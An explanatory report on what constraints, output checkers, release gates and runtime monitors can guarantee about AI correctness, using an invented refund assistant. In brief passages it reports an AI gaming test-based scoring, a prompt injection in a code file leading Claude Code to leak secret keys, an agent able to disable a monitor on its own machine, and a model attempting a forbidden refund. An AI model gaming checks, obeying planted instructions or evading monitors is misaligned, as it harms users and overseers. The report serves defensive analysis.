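# What constraint, inspection, gating and monitoring guarantee about AI system correctness

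## What does it mean to guarantee that an AI system is correct?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is correct when it meets its specification, a statement of which outputs or behaviour count as correct. A guarantee of correctness is a claim that the system meets its specification, or will continue to meet it, together with support for that claim, such as a mathematical proof, a measured error rate or a record of tests. Companies that run AI systems seldom have a strong guarantee for the system itself, so they put controls around it. They limit what the system may do, inspect its outputs, test each new version before release, and monitor it in use. Most of these methods, and most of the vocabulary, come from older fields such as fault-tolerant computing, computer security and statistics.

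The running example is an invented online shop whose AI assistant decides 10,000 refund requests a day. The assistant reads the customer's message and the order record, then pays or refuses the refund. It gets 4% of the requests wrong, so each day 400 customers either get a refund they aren't owed or are refused one they are owed. A real shop would not know its error rate this exactly, and nobody in this shop knows which 400 decisions are wrong.

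### Correct by what standard?

Calling 400 decisions wrong assumes a standard, which here is the shop's refund policy. In *Principles of Computer System Design*, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) define failure relative to such a standard. A fault is an underlying defect, an error is a wrong value caused by an active fault, and a failure occurs when a component does not produce the intended result at its interface. They add that formal specifications are rare in practice, so engineers tend to discover errors ad hoc, and that a violated specification may itself be at fault because someone left out an assumption when writing it.

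The specification also determines what a system may do when it cannot do its job. According to Saltzer and Kaashoek, a component that correctly reports its own output as questionable has met its specification and has not failed. The refund assistant can hand a hard case to a member of staff and still be correct, but only if the shop's specification allows that.

*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, from a solution specification, which describes how to verify that an output accomplishes it. The instruction "solve x³ − x = 0" serves as both, since anyone can check an answer by substituting it back into the equation. The question "Will AGI happen by 2027?" serves as neither, because artificial general intelligence has no agreed definition and there is no clear way to grade an answer.

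The clauses of a refund policy differ in how clear they are and how easily the shop can check them. "Unused goods within 30 days" is clear, and the order record settles the date, though not whether the goods are unused. "Goods that arrived damaged" is also fairly clear, but checking it requires knowing what happened to the parcel. "Goodwill refunds in exceptional circumstances" is both vague and hard to check, and two experienced employees could disagree about a request without either being mistaken. For requests under that clause, the 4% error rate is meaningful only if the shop first decides whose judgement counts.

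A clear policy can't ensure correct answers if nobody checks the answers against it. Stoica and colleagues cite an Air Canada customer service chatbot that gave a passenger wrong information about whether a ticket qualified for a refund. The airline eventually had to honour the policy its chatbot had described. Stoica and colleagues suggest specifying the policies that the chatbot's answers should be verified against.

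Correct behaviour is harder to specify for general-purpose AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, distinguishes specification from validation, which means establishing that a specification meets the needs of the user, the developer or society. Some AI developers now publish model "specifications" or "constitutions" that set out acceptable behaviour. The agenda treats this as an emerging best practice but calls human disagreement about how AI should behave a fundamentally unsolvable problem.

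It also describes how an AI system found weaknesses in how its programming work was scored and produced solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems. In the terms of Stoica and colleagues, the work met the solution specification (the tests) but not the statement specification. A guarantee that the work had passed its tests would have been true, but it would not have shown that the problems were solved.

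### One output, one version, or the system over time

A customer waiting for a refund wants to know whether a single output, the decision on that refund, is correct. A manager who must approve an update wants to know whether a version, meaning one fixed combination of model, instructions and tools, would make every decision correctly, including decisions on requests nobody has sent yet. The shop's owner needs the system to work month after month, while the supplier replaces versions, the policy changes and the Christmas season brings a different mix of complaints.

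People easily apply the same figure to all of these. The 4% describes one version of the system on one mix of requests. A customer can't learn from it whether her decision is among the 400, and the next update may change the figure.

Software engineers use different methods to check a version of a program, a single output and a long-running system. In *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, Namjoshi and Zuck describe classical verification as trying to prove that every potential execution of a program meets its specification. Such a proof guarantees a version of the program, but it takes a lot of work. They cite a proof for a 1,000-line compiler optimisation that needed a 10,000-line proof script and more than a person-year of expert effort. Their own method checks one output at a time. The program supplies a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple checker confirm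 that particular result. They call this a "selfish" form of verification because it validates only the runs that occur. For long-running systems, engineers use runtime verification, in which software observes a program as it operates. Namjoshi and Zuck describe it as scalable, but limited to detecting specific pitfalls.

A proof about every execution of one version of an AI system covers each of that version's outputs, but confirming a thousand individual decisions does not guarantee that the next one is correct. Neither a guarantee about every execution nor one about individual decisions applies to a new version unless someone shows that whatever supported it still holds.

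### Proof, bound, or evidence

The strength of a guarantee depends on what supports it. A proof shows that a property holds in every case where its stated assumptions hold. A statistical bound limits how often the property fails in a stated population, at a stated confidence level. Other evidence, such as passed tests, unsuccessful attacks, or a year without observed incidents, can be a good reason for confidence, but nobody can derive a limit on the error rate from it.

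*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) orders guarantees in nearly the same way. Its "empirical" guarantees cover a finite set of tested inputs, "distributional" ones cover a stipulated distribution of inputs, and "universal" ones cover every value that the AI could emit. The paper places alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour towards what its developers intend, at the distributional level when its assumptions hold. That seems generous, because a statistical bound in the sense used here requires a number, and training alone does not provide one.

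Their own result is a proof that depends heavily on its assumptions. They verify the software layer through which an AI agent acts, and prove that it allows only actions that comply with a set policy, whatever the AI attempts. The proof assumes that every external effect passes through this layer. It does not cover bugs in the operating system or hardware, or properties of content such as truthfulness. Similarly, in the shop, a proof that no refund exceeds the price of the order might hold for every possible request, but it would not show whether the customer was owed a refund.

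As an example of a bound, suppose the shop draws 1,000 of last month's decisions at random and careful reviewers find 40 of them wrong. The standard exact calculation then puts the error rate for last month's requests between about 2.9% and 5.4%, with 95% confidence. To say anything about next month's requests, the shop must assume they will resemble last month's, and the sample provides no evidence for that.

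Some researchers use the word "guarantee" only for the stronger kinds. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) accept either a formal proof, relative to a model of the world, that the system meets its specification, or a sound upper limit on the probability that it violates it. Casper and Mindermann conclude that current methods cannot give strong assurance of this sort about how the most capable AI systems behave, although further work may make it practical. Much of what developers now claim about the correctness of large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, therefore probably rests on evidence that sets no upper limit on the probability of a violation, or on limits that apply only to rather narrow populations.

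### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort requirements into two classes, because different kinds of evidence bear on them. A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a requirement that something good eventually happens. Surfing Complexity's *A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a post on a software blog, illustrates both with traffic lights. The lights for the two crossing roads must never be green at the same time, which is a safety property. A red light must eventually turn green, which is a liveness property. (The word "safety" is narrower here than in everyday speech. The bad thing may be harmless, so long as the specification forbids it.)

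*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized the distinction. If an execution violates a safety property, the violation happens at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can repair it. A liveness property has no such point, because the good thing might still happen after any finite sequence of events. A driver who has waited ten minutes at a red light may suspect that it is broken, but the wait does not prove that the light will never turn green.

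In the shop, "the assistant never pays out more than the customer spent" is a safety property, and "every request eventually receives a decision" is a liveness property. "Every request receives the right decision" combines the two kinds, because it requires that no wrong decision goes out and that a decision does go out. Alpern and Schneider likewise treat the correctness of ordinary programs as the combination of never finishing with a wrong result and eventually finishing. They prove that every property of a program's executions is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

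A system can satisfy one of the two halves completely without satisfying the other at all. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. For example, a refund assistant that never made a decision would make no wrong decisions, but it would also leave every request unresolved.

Liveness requirements in real specifications usually have implicit timescales, as Hillel Wayne observes in *safety and liveness*. A message about brunch that arrives ten days late might as well not have arrived. Once the shop writes the timescale down, say a decision within 24 hours, the requirement becomes a safety property, because a violation can now be detected at a definite moment.

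A system can violate its specification at a definite moment without anyone present being able to recognise it. A wrongful refund breaks the shop's specification as soon as the assistant issues it, but if the error depends on whether a vase was already cracked when it arrived, the order record will not show it.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker is any program, model or person that accepts or rejects an output. In the language of fault tolerance it is a detector, since it establishes whether a condition holds and leaves the output as it was. Checkers make mistakes in both directions. Suppose the shop installs one that examines all 10,000 decisions, with these invented results:

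| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 9,120 | 480 | 9,600 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Total | 9,220 | 780 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts, which is here 100 out of 400, or 25%. The false-block rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects, which is here 480 out of 9,600, or 5%. Coverage is the share of requests that receive an answer rather than a refusal to decide, a block or a referral. A decision to deny a refund counts as an answer. If the shop passes all rejected decisions to its staff, the assistant's coverage is 9,220 out of 10,000, or 92.2%.

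These rates have different denominators, so a miss rate of 25% does not mean that a quarter of accepted decisions are wrong. The shop cannot calculate either error rate from the checker's verdicts alone, because both require knowing which decisions were right.

### Where the four controls act

Constraint acts before an action takes effect. The shop fixes in advance what the assistant may do, whatever it concludes about a particular request. The assistant may pay only to the card that made the purchase, pay no more than the order was worth, and open no other customer's account. Security engineers have long followed a similar principle, called least privilege. In their agenda's companion report on AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text), Casper and Mindermann describe it as limiting an agent's capabilities to the minimum its current task requires.

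In inspection, a checker examines each output and accepts or rejects it. For example, a company might run a chatbot's replies through a classifier before the user sees them, or have a supervisor review every large refund before it is paid.

In gating, a new version of a system must pass a set of tests and judgements, called a release gate, before users receive it. The shop might run each update on several thousand old requests for which it has already determined the right answers, and install the update only if the results are good enough.

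Monitoring takes place while the system is in use. The shop keeps logs, counts complaints, rechecks a sample of past decisions and sets alarms for unusual patterns, such as a sudden jump in the share of refunds paid. The companion report's term for a similar practice is runtime assurance, which includes continuously comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline.

Other authors define these categories differently. Casper and Mindermann, for instance, classify output filters as monitoring, while this report classifies them as inspection because a filter can withhold the output it examines. Constraint and inspection can also look alike, since both can stop a refund before any money moves. A rule that blocks every payment above the order price is a constraint, because it applies to a kind of action regardless of the merits of the case. A supervisor who reads the customer's message and checks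 whether the policy entitles the customer to a refund is inspecting.

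## How does detecting a wrong output differ from producing a right one?

When a checker rejects a wrong refund decision, the shop avoids a mistake, but the customer still has no decision. Some early computers had the same problem. Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, describes two relay computers that Bell Telephone Laboratories built for the Aberdeen Proving Grounds. Two or three of their 8,900 relays failed each day. The machines checked their own operations, so these failures put no undetected errors into the results. But the machines ran unattended at night and over weekends, and a detected failure often stopped a calculation before it produced a result. Hamming therefore designed codes that let a machine correct errors as well as detect them.

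### Detectors and correctors

In the late 1990s, Arora and Kulkarni built a general theory of fault tolerance on this difference in *Detectors and Correctors*. They define a fault as any event that disturbs a program's state, such as a crash or a corrupted value. A detector, such as the shop's checker, only determines whether a condition holds, whereas a corrector also restores it when it fails. Alarms, acceptance tests and error-detecting codes are detectors, while resets, voting schemes and error-correcting codes are correctors.

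The formal definitions use two statements about the program's state. X is the condition of interest, and Z is the detector's signal that X holds. In the shop, X could be "this decision follows the refund policy" and Z could be "the checker has approved this decision". A detector must meet three requirements:

- Safeness: whenever Z is true, X is true.
- Progress: if X is true and stays true, Z eventually becomes true.
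- Stability: once Z is true, it stays true for as long as X does.

A corrector must meet the same requirements as a detector and must also satisfy convergence, which means that X eventually becomes true and then stays true. The definition of a detector doesn't require X ever to become true, so if a decision is wrong, the detector only has to withhold approval forever.

Real checkers do not fully meet this definition. The refund checker violates safeness whenever it approves a wrong decision, and it violates progress whenever it permanently blocks a right one. A detector in Arora and Kulkarni's sense therefore has a miss rate and a false-block rate of zero. In *Designing Efficient Fail-Safe Multitolerant Systems*, Jhumka and Suri treat these two mistakes separately, calling a detector complete if it stops every step that would lead the program to break a safety requirement, and accurate if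 it stops no other step. They connect completeness with safety and accuracy with liveness, since a detector that stops harmless steps can keep a program from ever finishing its work.

A program that suffers a fault may preserve safety, liveness, both or neither. Gärtner, in *Fundamentals of Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computing in Asynchronous Environments*, arranges the possibilities in a table much like this one:

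| | Eventually does its job | May never do its job |
|---|---|---|
| Never does anything forbidden | Hides the fault ("masking") | Fail-safe |
| May do something forbidden | Recovers from the fault ("nonmasking") | No fault tolerance |

In Arora and Kulkarni's example, a program reads a value from memory, but a fault can remove the value first. The fail-safe version checks that the value is present before reading, so after a fault it may return nothing but never returns a wrong value. The recovering version restores the missing value, for instance from a disk, but doesn't wait for that before reading, so it may return a wrong value first and the right one later. The fault-hiding version restores the value, checks that it is there, and only then reads it.

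Arora and Kulkarni prove that fail-safe programs contain detectors, programs that recover contain correctors, and programs that hide faults contain both. The proofs apply to programs that engineers make by adding protection to an existing program. "Contain" is used loosely here to mean that the protected program as a whole behaves as a detector or a corrector, so an engineer may not find a separate part with that job.

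In another of Arora and Kulkarni's examples, a system receives three copies of the same input, and a fault may corrupt one of them. The unprotected program passes on the first copy. A detector compares the first copy with the other two and lets it through only if it matches at least one of them. When the first copy is corrupted, this program is safe but never produces an output. The corrector they add passes on the second or third copy if it agrees with another. Comparing the copies is enough to show that the first is wrong, but the right value has to come from one of the others.

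### What the proofs assume

All of these results hold only for a named class of faults. Gärtner gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket's ground control system, which hid the failure of a single component (fault-hiding) but only stopped in a safe state if two components failed in succession (fail-safe). Neither label covers faults that the designers left off their list.

Arora and Kulkarni also assume that a run contains only finitely many faults, because a program that faults keep interrupting may never finish, though in practice the faults only have to stop for long enough. They assume that whether the program's next step is allowed depends only on its current state. A rule such as "no more than one refund per order" depends on the past, but it satisfies this assumption if the program's state includes a record of earlier refunds. Finally, they assume that the original program meets its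 specification whenever no fault occurs.

The idea of a program that works until something disturbs it doesn't fit AI systems well. The refund assistant gets 4% of requests wrong on an ordinary day with every server running normally. The shop could count each wrong decision as a fault and apply the theory to one request at a time, but it would then need a detector for "this decision follows the refund policy". Arora and Kulkarni prove that each action a program can take has a condition under which it is safe. They don't prove that anyone can evaluate that condition with the information available. For example, the shop's order record doesn't show what state a vase arrived in.

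Jhumka and Suri offer an algorithm that adds detectors automatically, but it requires a program with finitely many states and a safety specification in formal logic. A policy that allows "goodwill refunds in exceptional circumstances" is not such a specification. The theory therefore gives the shop no reason to expect a perfect checker, though it does make clear what even a perfect checker would leave undone.

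### The same gap in error codes

With error codes, we can count how much more correction requires than detection. A code adds extra bits to a message so that only some bit patterns are legal. The simplest code adds one parity bit, which the sender chooses so that the total number of 1s is even. For two bits of data, the legal patterns are 000, 011, 101 and 110. If noise flips one bit, the number of 1s becomes odd, and the receiver detects the error. But a receiver who gets 001 cannot tell whether the sender sent 000, 011 or 101, because each is one flip away.

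The minimum distance of a code, d, is the smallest number of flips that turns one legal pattern into another. For the parity code it is 2. Fewer than d flips cannot produce a different legal pattern, so a receiver can detect up to d − 1 flips. To correct an error, the receiver chooses the legal pattern nearest to the one that arrived. After t flips, the arriving pattern is t steps from the original and at least d − t steps from every other legal pattern. The original is certain to be the nearest only if t is smaller than d − t. As Saltzer and Kaashoek put it, a code can detect d − 1 errors and correct (d − 1)/2, rounded down.

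| Minimum distance | Flips a receiver can detect | Flips a receiver can correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |

A receiver can't always get a code's maximum correction and maximum detection at the same time. With a distance of 3, two flips can leave a pattern one flip from another legal pattern. A receiver that corrects errors will then change the message into the wrong one, while a receiver that only detects errors would reject it. Hamming pointed out that designers can trade one ability for the other. They can use a code with distance 5 to correct two flips, to correct one and detect three, or to detect four and correct none.

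Extra information can allow a detector to correct errors too. Suppose the receiver can identify which bit is unreadable, say the middle one in a pattern that starts with 0 and ends with 1. Only 011 is legal, so the parity bit, which could only detect an error before, is now enough to recover the message. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe disk arrays that rely on this. A failed disk usually reports its own failure, so the system can identify which data to rebuild.

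When a question has only two possible answers, knowing that one is wrong is enough to identify the right one. Santra, Datta and Ghosh (2026), in *Peeking Inside LLMs*, trained a small neural network to predict, from signals inside a language model, whether the model's answer to a legal question was correct. The model predicted bail decisions correctly in 54.84% of cases. Reversing every answer that the network flagged as wrong raised this to 74.85%. When the flagged answers were withheld instead, accuracy on the remaining answers was 84.52%.

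If the same detector produced both figures, as the paper's wording suggests, algebra gives the share of cases that still got an answer. The system that withholds must answer about 43% of cases, with 36% of all cases right and 7% wrong. On this reading, its answers are right more often than those of the system that reverses (36.35 out of 43.0, or 84.5%, against 75%), but withholding cut the share of all cases with a right answer from 55% to about 36%, while reversing raised it to 75%.

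Santra and colleagues note that reversing a wrong answer works only for questions with two possible answers. Knowing that a sum is wrong still leaves many other numbers that could be right. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), asking the model to try again corrected at most 11.8% of its errors.

### One checker and 10,000 refunds

Suppose the shop replaces its old checker, which missed a quarter of the wrong decisions, with a better one. The new checker misses 10% of wrong decisions and blocks 5% of right ones. On a day with 10,000 requests it produces these results:

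| | Released | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 9,120 | 480 | 9,600 |
| Wrong decisions | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 9,160 | 840 | 10,000 |

The checker lowers the error rate among released decisions from 4% to about 0.44% (40 out of 9,160). But it also lowers the share of requests that receive a right decision from 96% to 91.2%, because it blocks 480 right decisions and produces none.

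More generally, let e be the assistant's error rate, m the checker's miss rate and b its false-block rate. Then:

- errors among released decisions = em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − b))
- right decisions delivered, as a share of requests = (1 − e)(1 − b)

More than half of the blocked decisions, 480 out of 840, were right. The checker blocks only 5% of right decisions, but there are 24 times as many right decisions as wrong ones. The shop therefore can't reduce its mistakes by reversing the blocked decisions, even though its decisions have only two values. Reversing all 840 would turn 360 wrong decisions into right ones and 480 right decisions into wrong ones. The shop would then make 520 mistakes a day, more than it made with no checker. Reversal helps only if most of the flagged answers are wrong, which is far more likely for a model that is right 55% of the time than for one that is right 96% of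 the time.

These invented rates may also be better than a real checker's. In *EduPanel* (2026), human experts reviewed the output of an AI system that judges teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct outputs. Judging a teaching video is quite different from judging a refund, so the shop shouldn't expect the same rates. But a refund checker with those rates would release 224 wrong decisions and block 960 right ones. About 2.5% of released decisions would be wrong, and only 86.4% of requests would get a right decision.

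### Why one number is not enough

Researchers who study systems that may decline to answer usually report both coverage and selective risk, the error rate among the answers given. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) explains that no single score is enough because a refusal is neither correct nor incorrect, so any score over all the questions must assign it a value. Overall accuracy counts a refusal as a wrong answer, while the rate of wrong answers over all questions counts it as a right one. Subtracting that rate from accuracy places a refusal halfway between the two. Accuracy on answered questions avoids the choice by leaving refusals out, but it doesn't show the lost coverage.

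The shop's figures show how much depends on this choice:

| | No checker | New checker | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions, share of requests | 96% | 91.2% | 0% |
| Wrong decisions, share of requests | 4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Right minus wrong | 92 points | 90.8 points | 0 points |
| Errors among released decisions | 4% | 0.44% | undefined |
| Coverage | 100% | 91.6% | 0% |

The checker makes the system better by two of these measures and worse by the other three, because the measures differ in how heavily they penalize leaving a customer without a decision.

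A shop that has settled that question can combine the figures. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores a right answer as a gain of 1 − τ, a wrong answer as a loss of τ, and a refusal as zero, where τ is between 0 and 1 and is higher when errors matter more. The new checker prevents 360 wrong decisions but also 480 right ones, so it is worth using only if a wrong decision does more than 480/360, or about 1.33, times as much harm as a right decision does good. The break-even value of τ is 4/7, or about 0.57. A furniture shop that pays large refunds might be well above that value, while a shop that sells phone cases might be below it.

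A system that refuses everything is never wrong, but its error rate among released decisions is undefined rather than zero, because there are no released decisions to divide by. A table that reports only error rates therefore has no valid number for this system.

Few companies would install a system that never answers, but they can move towards one gradually. As *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains, a typical system computes a score for its uncertainty and answers only when the score is below some threshold. Lowering the threshold can reduce the error rate and never increases the number of questions answered. A developer under pressure to report fewer errors can therefore often do so without improving any answers.

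### Is the difference only verbal?

Someone could object that this distinction is only about words. Customers never see the decisions that the checker blocks, and about 99.6% of the decisions they do see are right, compared with 96% without a checker. To them, the assistant seems more accurate. On this view, they have no reason to care whether the model improved or a filter blocked some of its errors.

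The objection is correct for customers who receive a decision. They have more reason to trust it than before, and "more accurate when it answers" is a fair description as long as the shop states the coverage next to it. The description is most useful where the specification allows refusals and a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer. A pharmacist who consults an AI system about drug interactions may well prefer one that often returns "not sure", because she can look up the answer elsewhere.

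We can also fairly call the whole shop more accurate if staff take over the blocked requests. If they decide all 840 correctly, 9,960 of 10,000 customers get the right decision, compared with 9,600 when the assistant works alone. In Arora and Kulkarni's terms, the staff are now the corrector. The checker still contributes by selecting which decisions they review. The 840 it blocks include 360 wrong ones, whereas 840 picked at random would include, on average, about 34.

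The description misleads when people take it as a customer's chance of getting the right decision after sending a request. That chance fell from 96% to 91.2%. The objection covers only people who got an answer and leaves out the 480 whose right decisions the checker blocked. If nobody follows up on their requests, some of them will never receive money they are owed. For them, silence is hardly different from a wrongful refusal, and the shop should arguably count it as an error.

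Blocks can also be concentrated in one type of request, which an average doesn't show. Suppose 1,000 of the day's requests concern damaged goods, and 500 of the 840 blocks are for these requests. Half of those customers get no decision from the assistant, compared with fewer than 4% of everyone else. The error rate of 0.44% then covers only half of the damage claims the shop receives, so it's a poor guide to how the assistant handles them.

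Comparing suppliers by error rate alone can mislead in the same way. If a rival system answers 99% of requests and gets 1% of those answers wrong, its error rate is more than twice that of the filtered assistant, but it still gives a right decision on about 98% of all requests. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* recommends comparing error rates at equal coverage, which would keep the shop from rejecting the rival just because its overall error rate is higher.

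The difference also matters in practice, because catching more wrong decisions does not produce more right ones. The miss rate does not appear in the formula for right decisions delivered, (1 − e)(1 − b), so the shop could reduce its checker's misses to zero without one more customer getting a right decision from the assistant. If it also eliminated false blocks, the checker would be perfect and every decision it released would be right, but it would release only 9,600 decisions, and 400 customers would still be waiting.

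## What can restricting an AI system's access and actions guarantee?

In some of its 400 daily mistakes, the refund assistant pays customers who should have received nothing. The shop can limit these losses without finding out which decisions are wrong. If its payment software rejects every refund above 100 dollars, no single mistaken payment can exceed that amount, whatever the customer writes or the assistant concludes.

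If the shop receives 10,000 requests in a day and pays at most one refund for each, the 100-dollar cap on each refund limits the day's loss to 1 million dollars, even if every decision is a wrongful refund. If the assistant makes only 400 mistakes, the limit falls to 40,000 dollars, but it then depends on an error rate that may change. Capping the day's total refunds at 30,000 dollars gives a lower limit that does not depend on the error rate. However, once refunds reach that total, the software turns away every later customer, including those with a valid claim.

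These limits hold only if every payment passes through the software that applies the caps. Computer scientists worked out the requirements for such software in the 1970s.

### Reference monitors and least privilege

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a component called a reference monitor, which checks each action of a program against a policy before the action takes effect. He set three conditions for it:

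- It checks every action, and the program has no way around it.
- The program cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The shop's payment software would not be a reference monitor if the assistant could issue store credit through another system that has no cap, if the assistant could edit the cap, or if the code that applies the cap were too large for anyone to check fully.

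Products that control AI agents do not always meet these conditions. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe their company's product, which checks each command an agent proposes to run on a computer. They concede that it only partly resists tampering. It runs on the same machine as the agent, so an agent that can run commands there can also edit the settings that turn the check on. The product signs its logs so that an operator can later detect changes to them, but this does not stop an agent from turning the check off.

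In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published design principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, complete mediation, is essentially Anderson's requirement that nothing gets around the check, and it ensures that the policy applies to every action. Another, least privilege, concerns how much the policy allows. A system can therefore follow one of these principles and break the other.

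An attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, illustrates the difference. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, among others, describes the attack. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it mistakenly exempted an ordinary network command. An instruction hidden in a code file led the assistant to leak secret keys with that command. The rules allowed too much, and the paper classifies the attack as a failure of least privilege and of control over information, but not of complete mediation.

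### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that meets all of Anderson's conditions still cannot enforce every policy. Fred Schneider proved this in 2000 for a monitor that watches a program, does not know what it will do next, and can respond to a forbidden step only by stopping it. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2018) summarises the result as showing that the policies such a monitor can enforce are exactly the safety properties.

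Here, a monitor "enforces" a policy only if it is both sound and transparent. It is sound if everything the program visibly does complies with the policy, and transparent if it leaves alone any program that would have complied anyway. Without the transparency requirement, a monitor that blocked every action would count as enforcing any prohibition.

Schneider's monitor can stop a program just before the step that would violate a safety property, but stopping the program cannot bring about the good event that a liveness property requires. In fault-tolerance terms, the monitor makes the program fail-safe.

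Jay Ligatti and colleagues later studied a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can hold back a program's actions, release them later, and insert actions of its own. For example, it can enforce the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. It holds each payment until the confirmation arrives and then releases both. If no confirmation arrives, the payment never happens, so the policy still holds.

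Edit automata can enforce all safety properties, some liveness properties, and some policies that are neither. Roughly, the policy must permit an endless run exactly when that run reaches infinitely many points where it could stop and still comply.

This extra power depends on being able to delay an action without the program detecting it. Ligatti and colleagues pointed out that a monitor cannot simulate sending an email, wait to see what the program does with the reply, and then block the email. Khoury and Hallé therefore sort actions by what a monitor can do about them. It can both block and insert some actions, such as opening a file. It can block an email but not create one, and insert a delay but not remove one. It can only observe certain other events.

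### Gates in front of irreversible actions

AI agents send email, move money and change records in other companies' systems, and nobody can reliably undo these actions. In the single-author preprint *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which policies a gate can enforce if it has to decide before each irreversible action. (This is different from a release gate.) Ray's gate allows, blocks or replaces each action the agent proposes, based on that action and those already taken.

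Ray proves that such a gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise when the next action would violate the policy. In the theorem, this memory consists of a fixed number of stored values, plus counters that the gate can keep separately for each recipient.

If both conditions hold, the gate is straightforward to build. It keeps its records up to date and blocks exactly the actions that would break the policy.

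To see why the policy has to be a safety property, suppose it is not. Then some endless sequence of actions breaks the policy, even though every finite beginning of it could still have continued in a permitted way. At each step, the gate has observed only such a beginning, and transparency rules out blocking a sequence that might still turn out to be permitted. The gate therefore allows every step, and the agent carries out the whole forbidden sequence. This part of the proof is short enough for readers to check, so it matters less that the paper is a preprint.

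Ray applies the theorem to an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. One of its policies, a spending cap, limits the total that any recipient can receive in a day. The gate must keep a running total for each recipient. If the limit is 100 dollars and a recipient has already received 70, the gate allows a transfer of 20 dollars and then refuses another 20, because that would bring the total to 110. If its clock is trustworthy, the gate enforces the cap exactly.

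Another policy forbids the assistant from sending anything after the user withdraws access. The gate can enforce this policy exactly too, because it only has to record whether the user has withdrawn access.

The assistant also must not email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. The gate can look up the recipient, but whether a message contains personal data depends on the message's meaning. "The man from number 12 is back in hospital" contains no name, yet the neighbours would know who it is about. The theorem covers this policy only if something can identify personal data without error. In practice a person or a language model has to judge, and none of the 23 language-model judges that Ray tested on a related task was perfect. With a fallible judge, the gate guarantees only that no flagged email goes to anyone outside the list. Unflagged emails may still contain personal data.

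The gate cannot enforce the policy that every payment is eventually confirmed, but for a different reason. It has to decide on the payment before anyone knows whether a confirmation will come. If it allows the payment and no confirmation follows, the assistant has broken the policy, and the gate cannot recall the money. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped one that the customer would have confirmed. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's gate has to allow or block it immediately.

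| Policy | What the gate needs to know | Can the gate enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| No recipient gets more than a set amount per day | Running totals and the date | Yes |
| Nothing goes out after the user withdraws access | Whether the user has withdrawn it | Yes |
| No personal data goes to strangers | What the message means | Only as well as the judge can tell |
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | What will happen later | No |

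Adding a deadline would not let a gate enforce the last policy. A requirement for confirmation within 24 hours is a safety property, but it is violated when the 24 hours run out, and a gate can't stop time from passing. The theorem applies only where the gate can block whatever event would violate the policy. The shop could instead adopt a different policy that requires confirmation before payment. A gate can enforce that exactly, but some customers would wait longer for their money.

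Ray also shows that if a policy language has two counters that can go down as well as up, no program can determine, for every set of rules, whether the rules ever forbid an action. A program can determine this when the counters only go up, which is enough for caps, quotas and withdrawals of access. A shop that uses only these simpler rules can therefore detect a cap mistyped so badly that it never applies.

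### Compliant but wrong

Suppose two customers named Maria Lopez each order an 80-dollar vase, and only one vase arrives broken. The assistant confuses their orders and refunds the customer whose vase is fine, so the customer with the broken vase gets no refund. The payment breaks neither rule, because it is below the 100-dollar cap and goes to the card that paid for the refunded order.

The cap can also block a correct decision. If another customer's broken vase cost 150 dollars, the software rejects the refund, and a member of staff has to step in. The 100-dollar limit holds whether the assistant gets 4% of requests wrong or 40%, so it provides no evidence about the assistant's accuracy.

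More detailed rules help, but an agent can obey all of them and still fail. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe Agent-C, a system that checks each action an agent proposes against written rules before the action runs. They tested it on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. The shop's rules required refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to PayPal. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make that payment, even though its instructions included the rule. With Agent-C, the agent refused and referred the case to a human.

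| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the rules, without Agent-C | 77.4% | 83.7% |
| Followed the rules, with Agent-C | 100% | 100% |
| Completed the task within the rules, without Agent-C | 71.8% | 66.1% |
| Completed the task within the rules, with Agent-C | 75.2% | 70.6% |

With Agent-C, the agents never broke a rule, but they still failed to complete between a quarter and a third of the tasks. Agent-C slightly increased the number of completed tasks, possibly because it also makes the model try again after it proposes a forbidden action. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may well complete more tasks, but perfect compliance would not be evidence that they do.

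### Agents that can run any command

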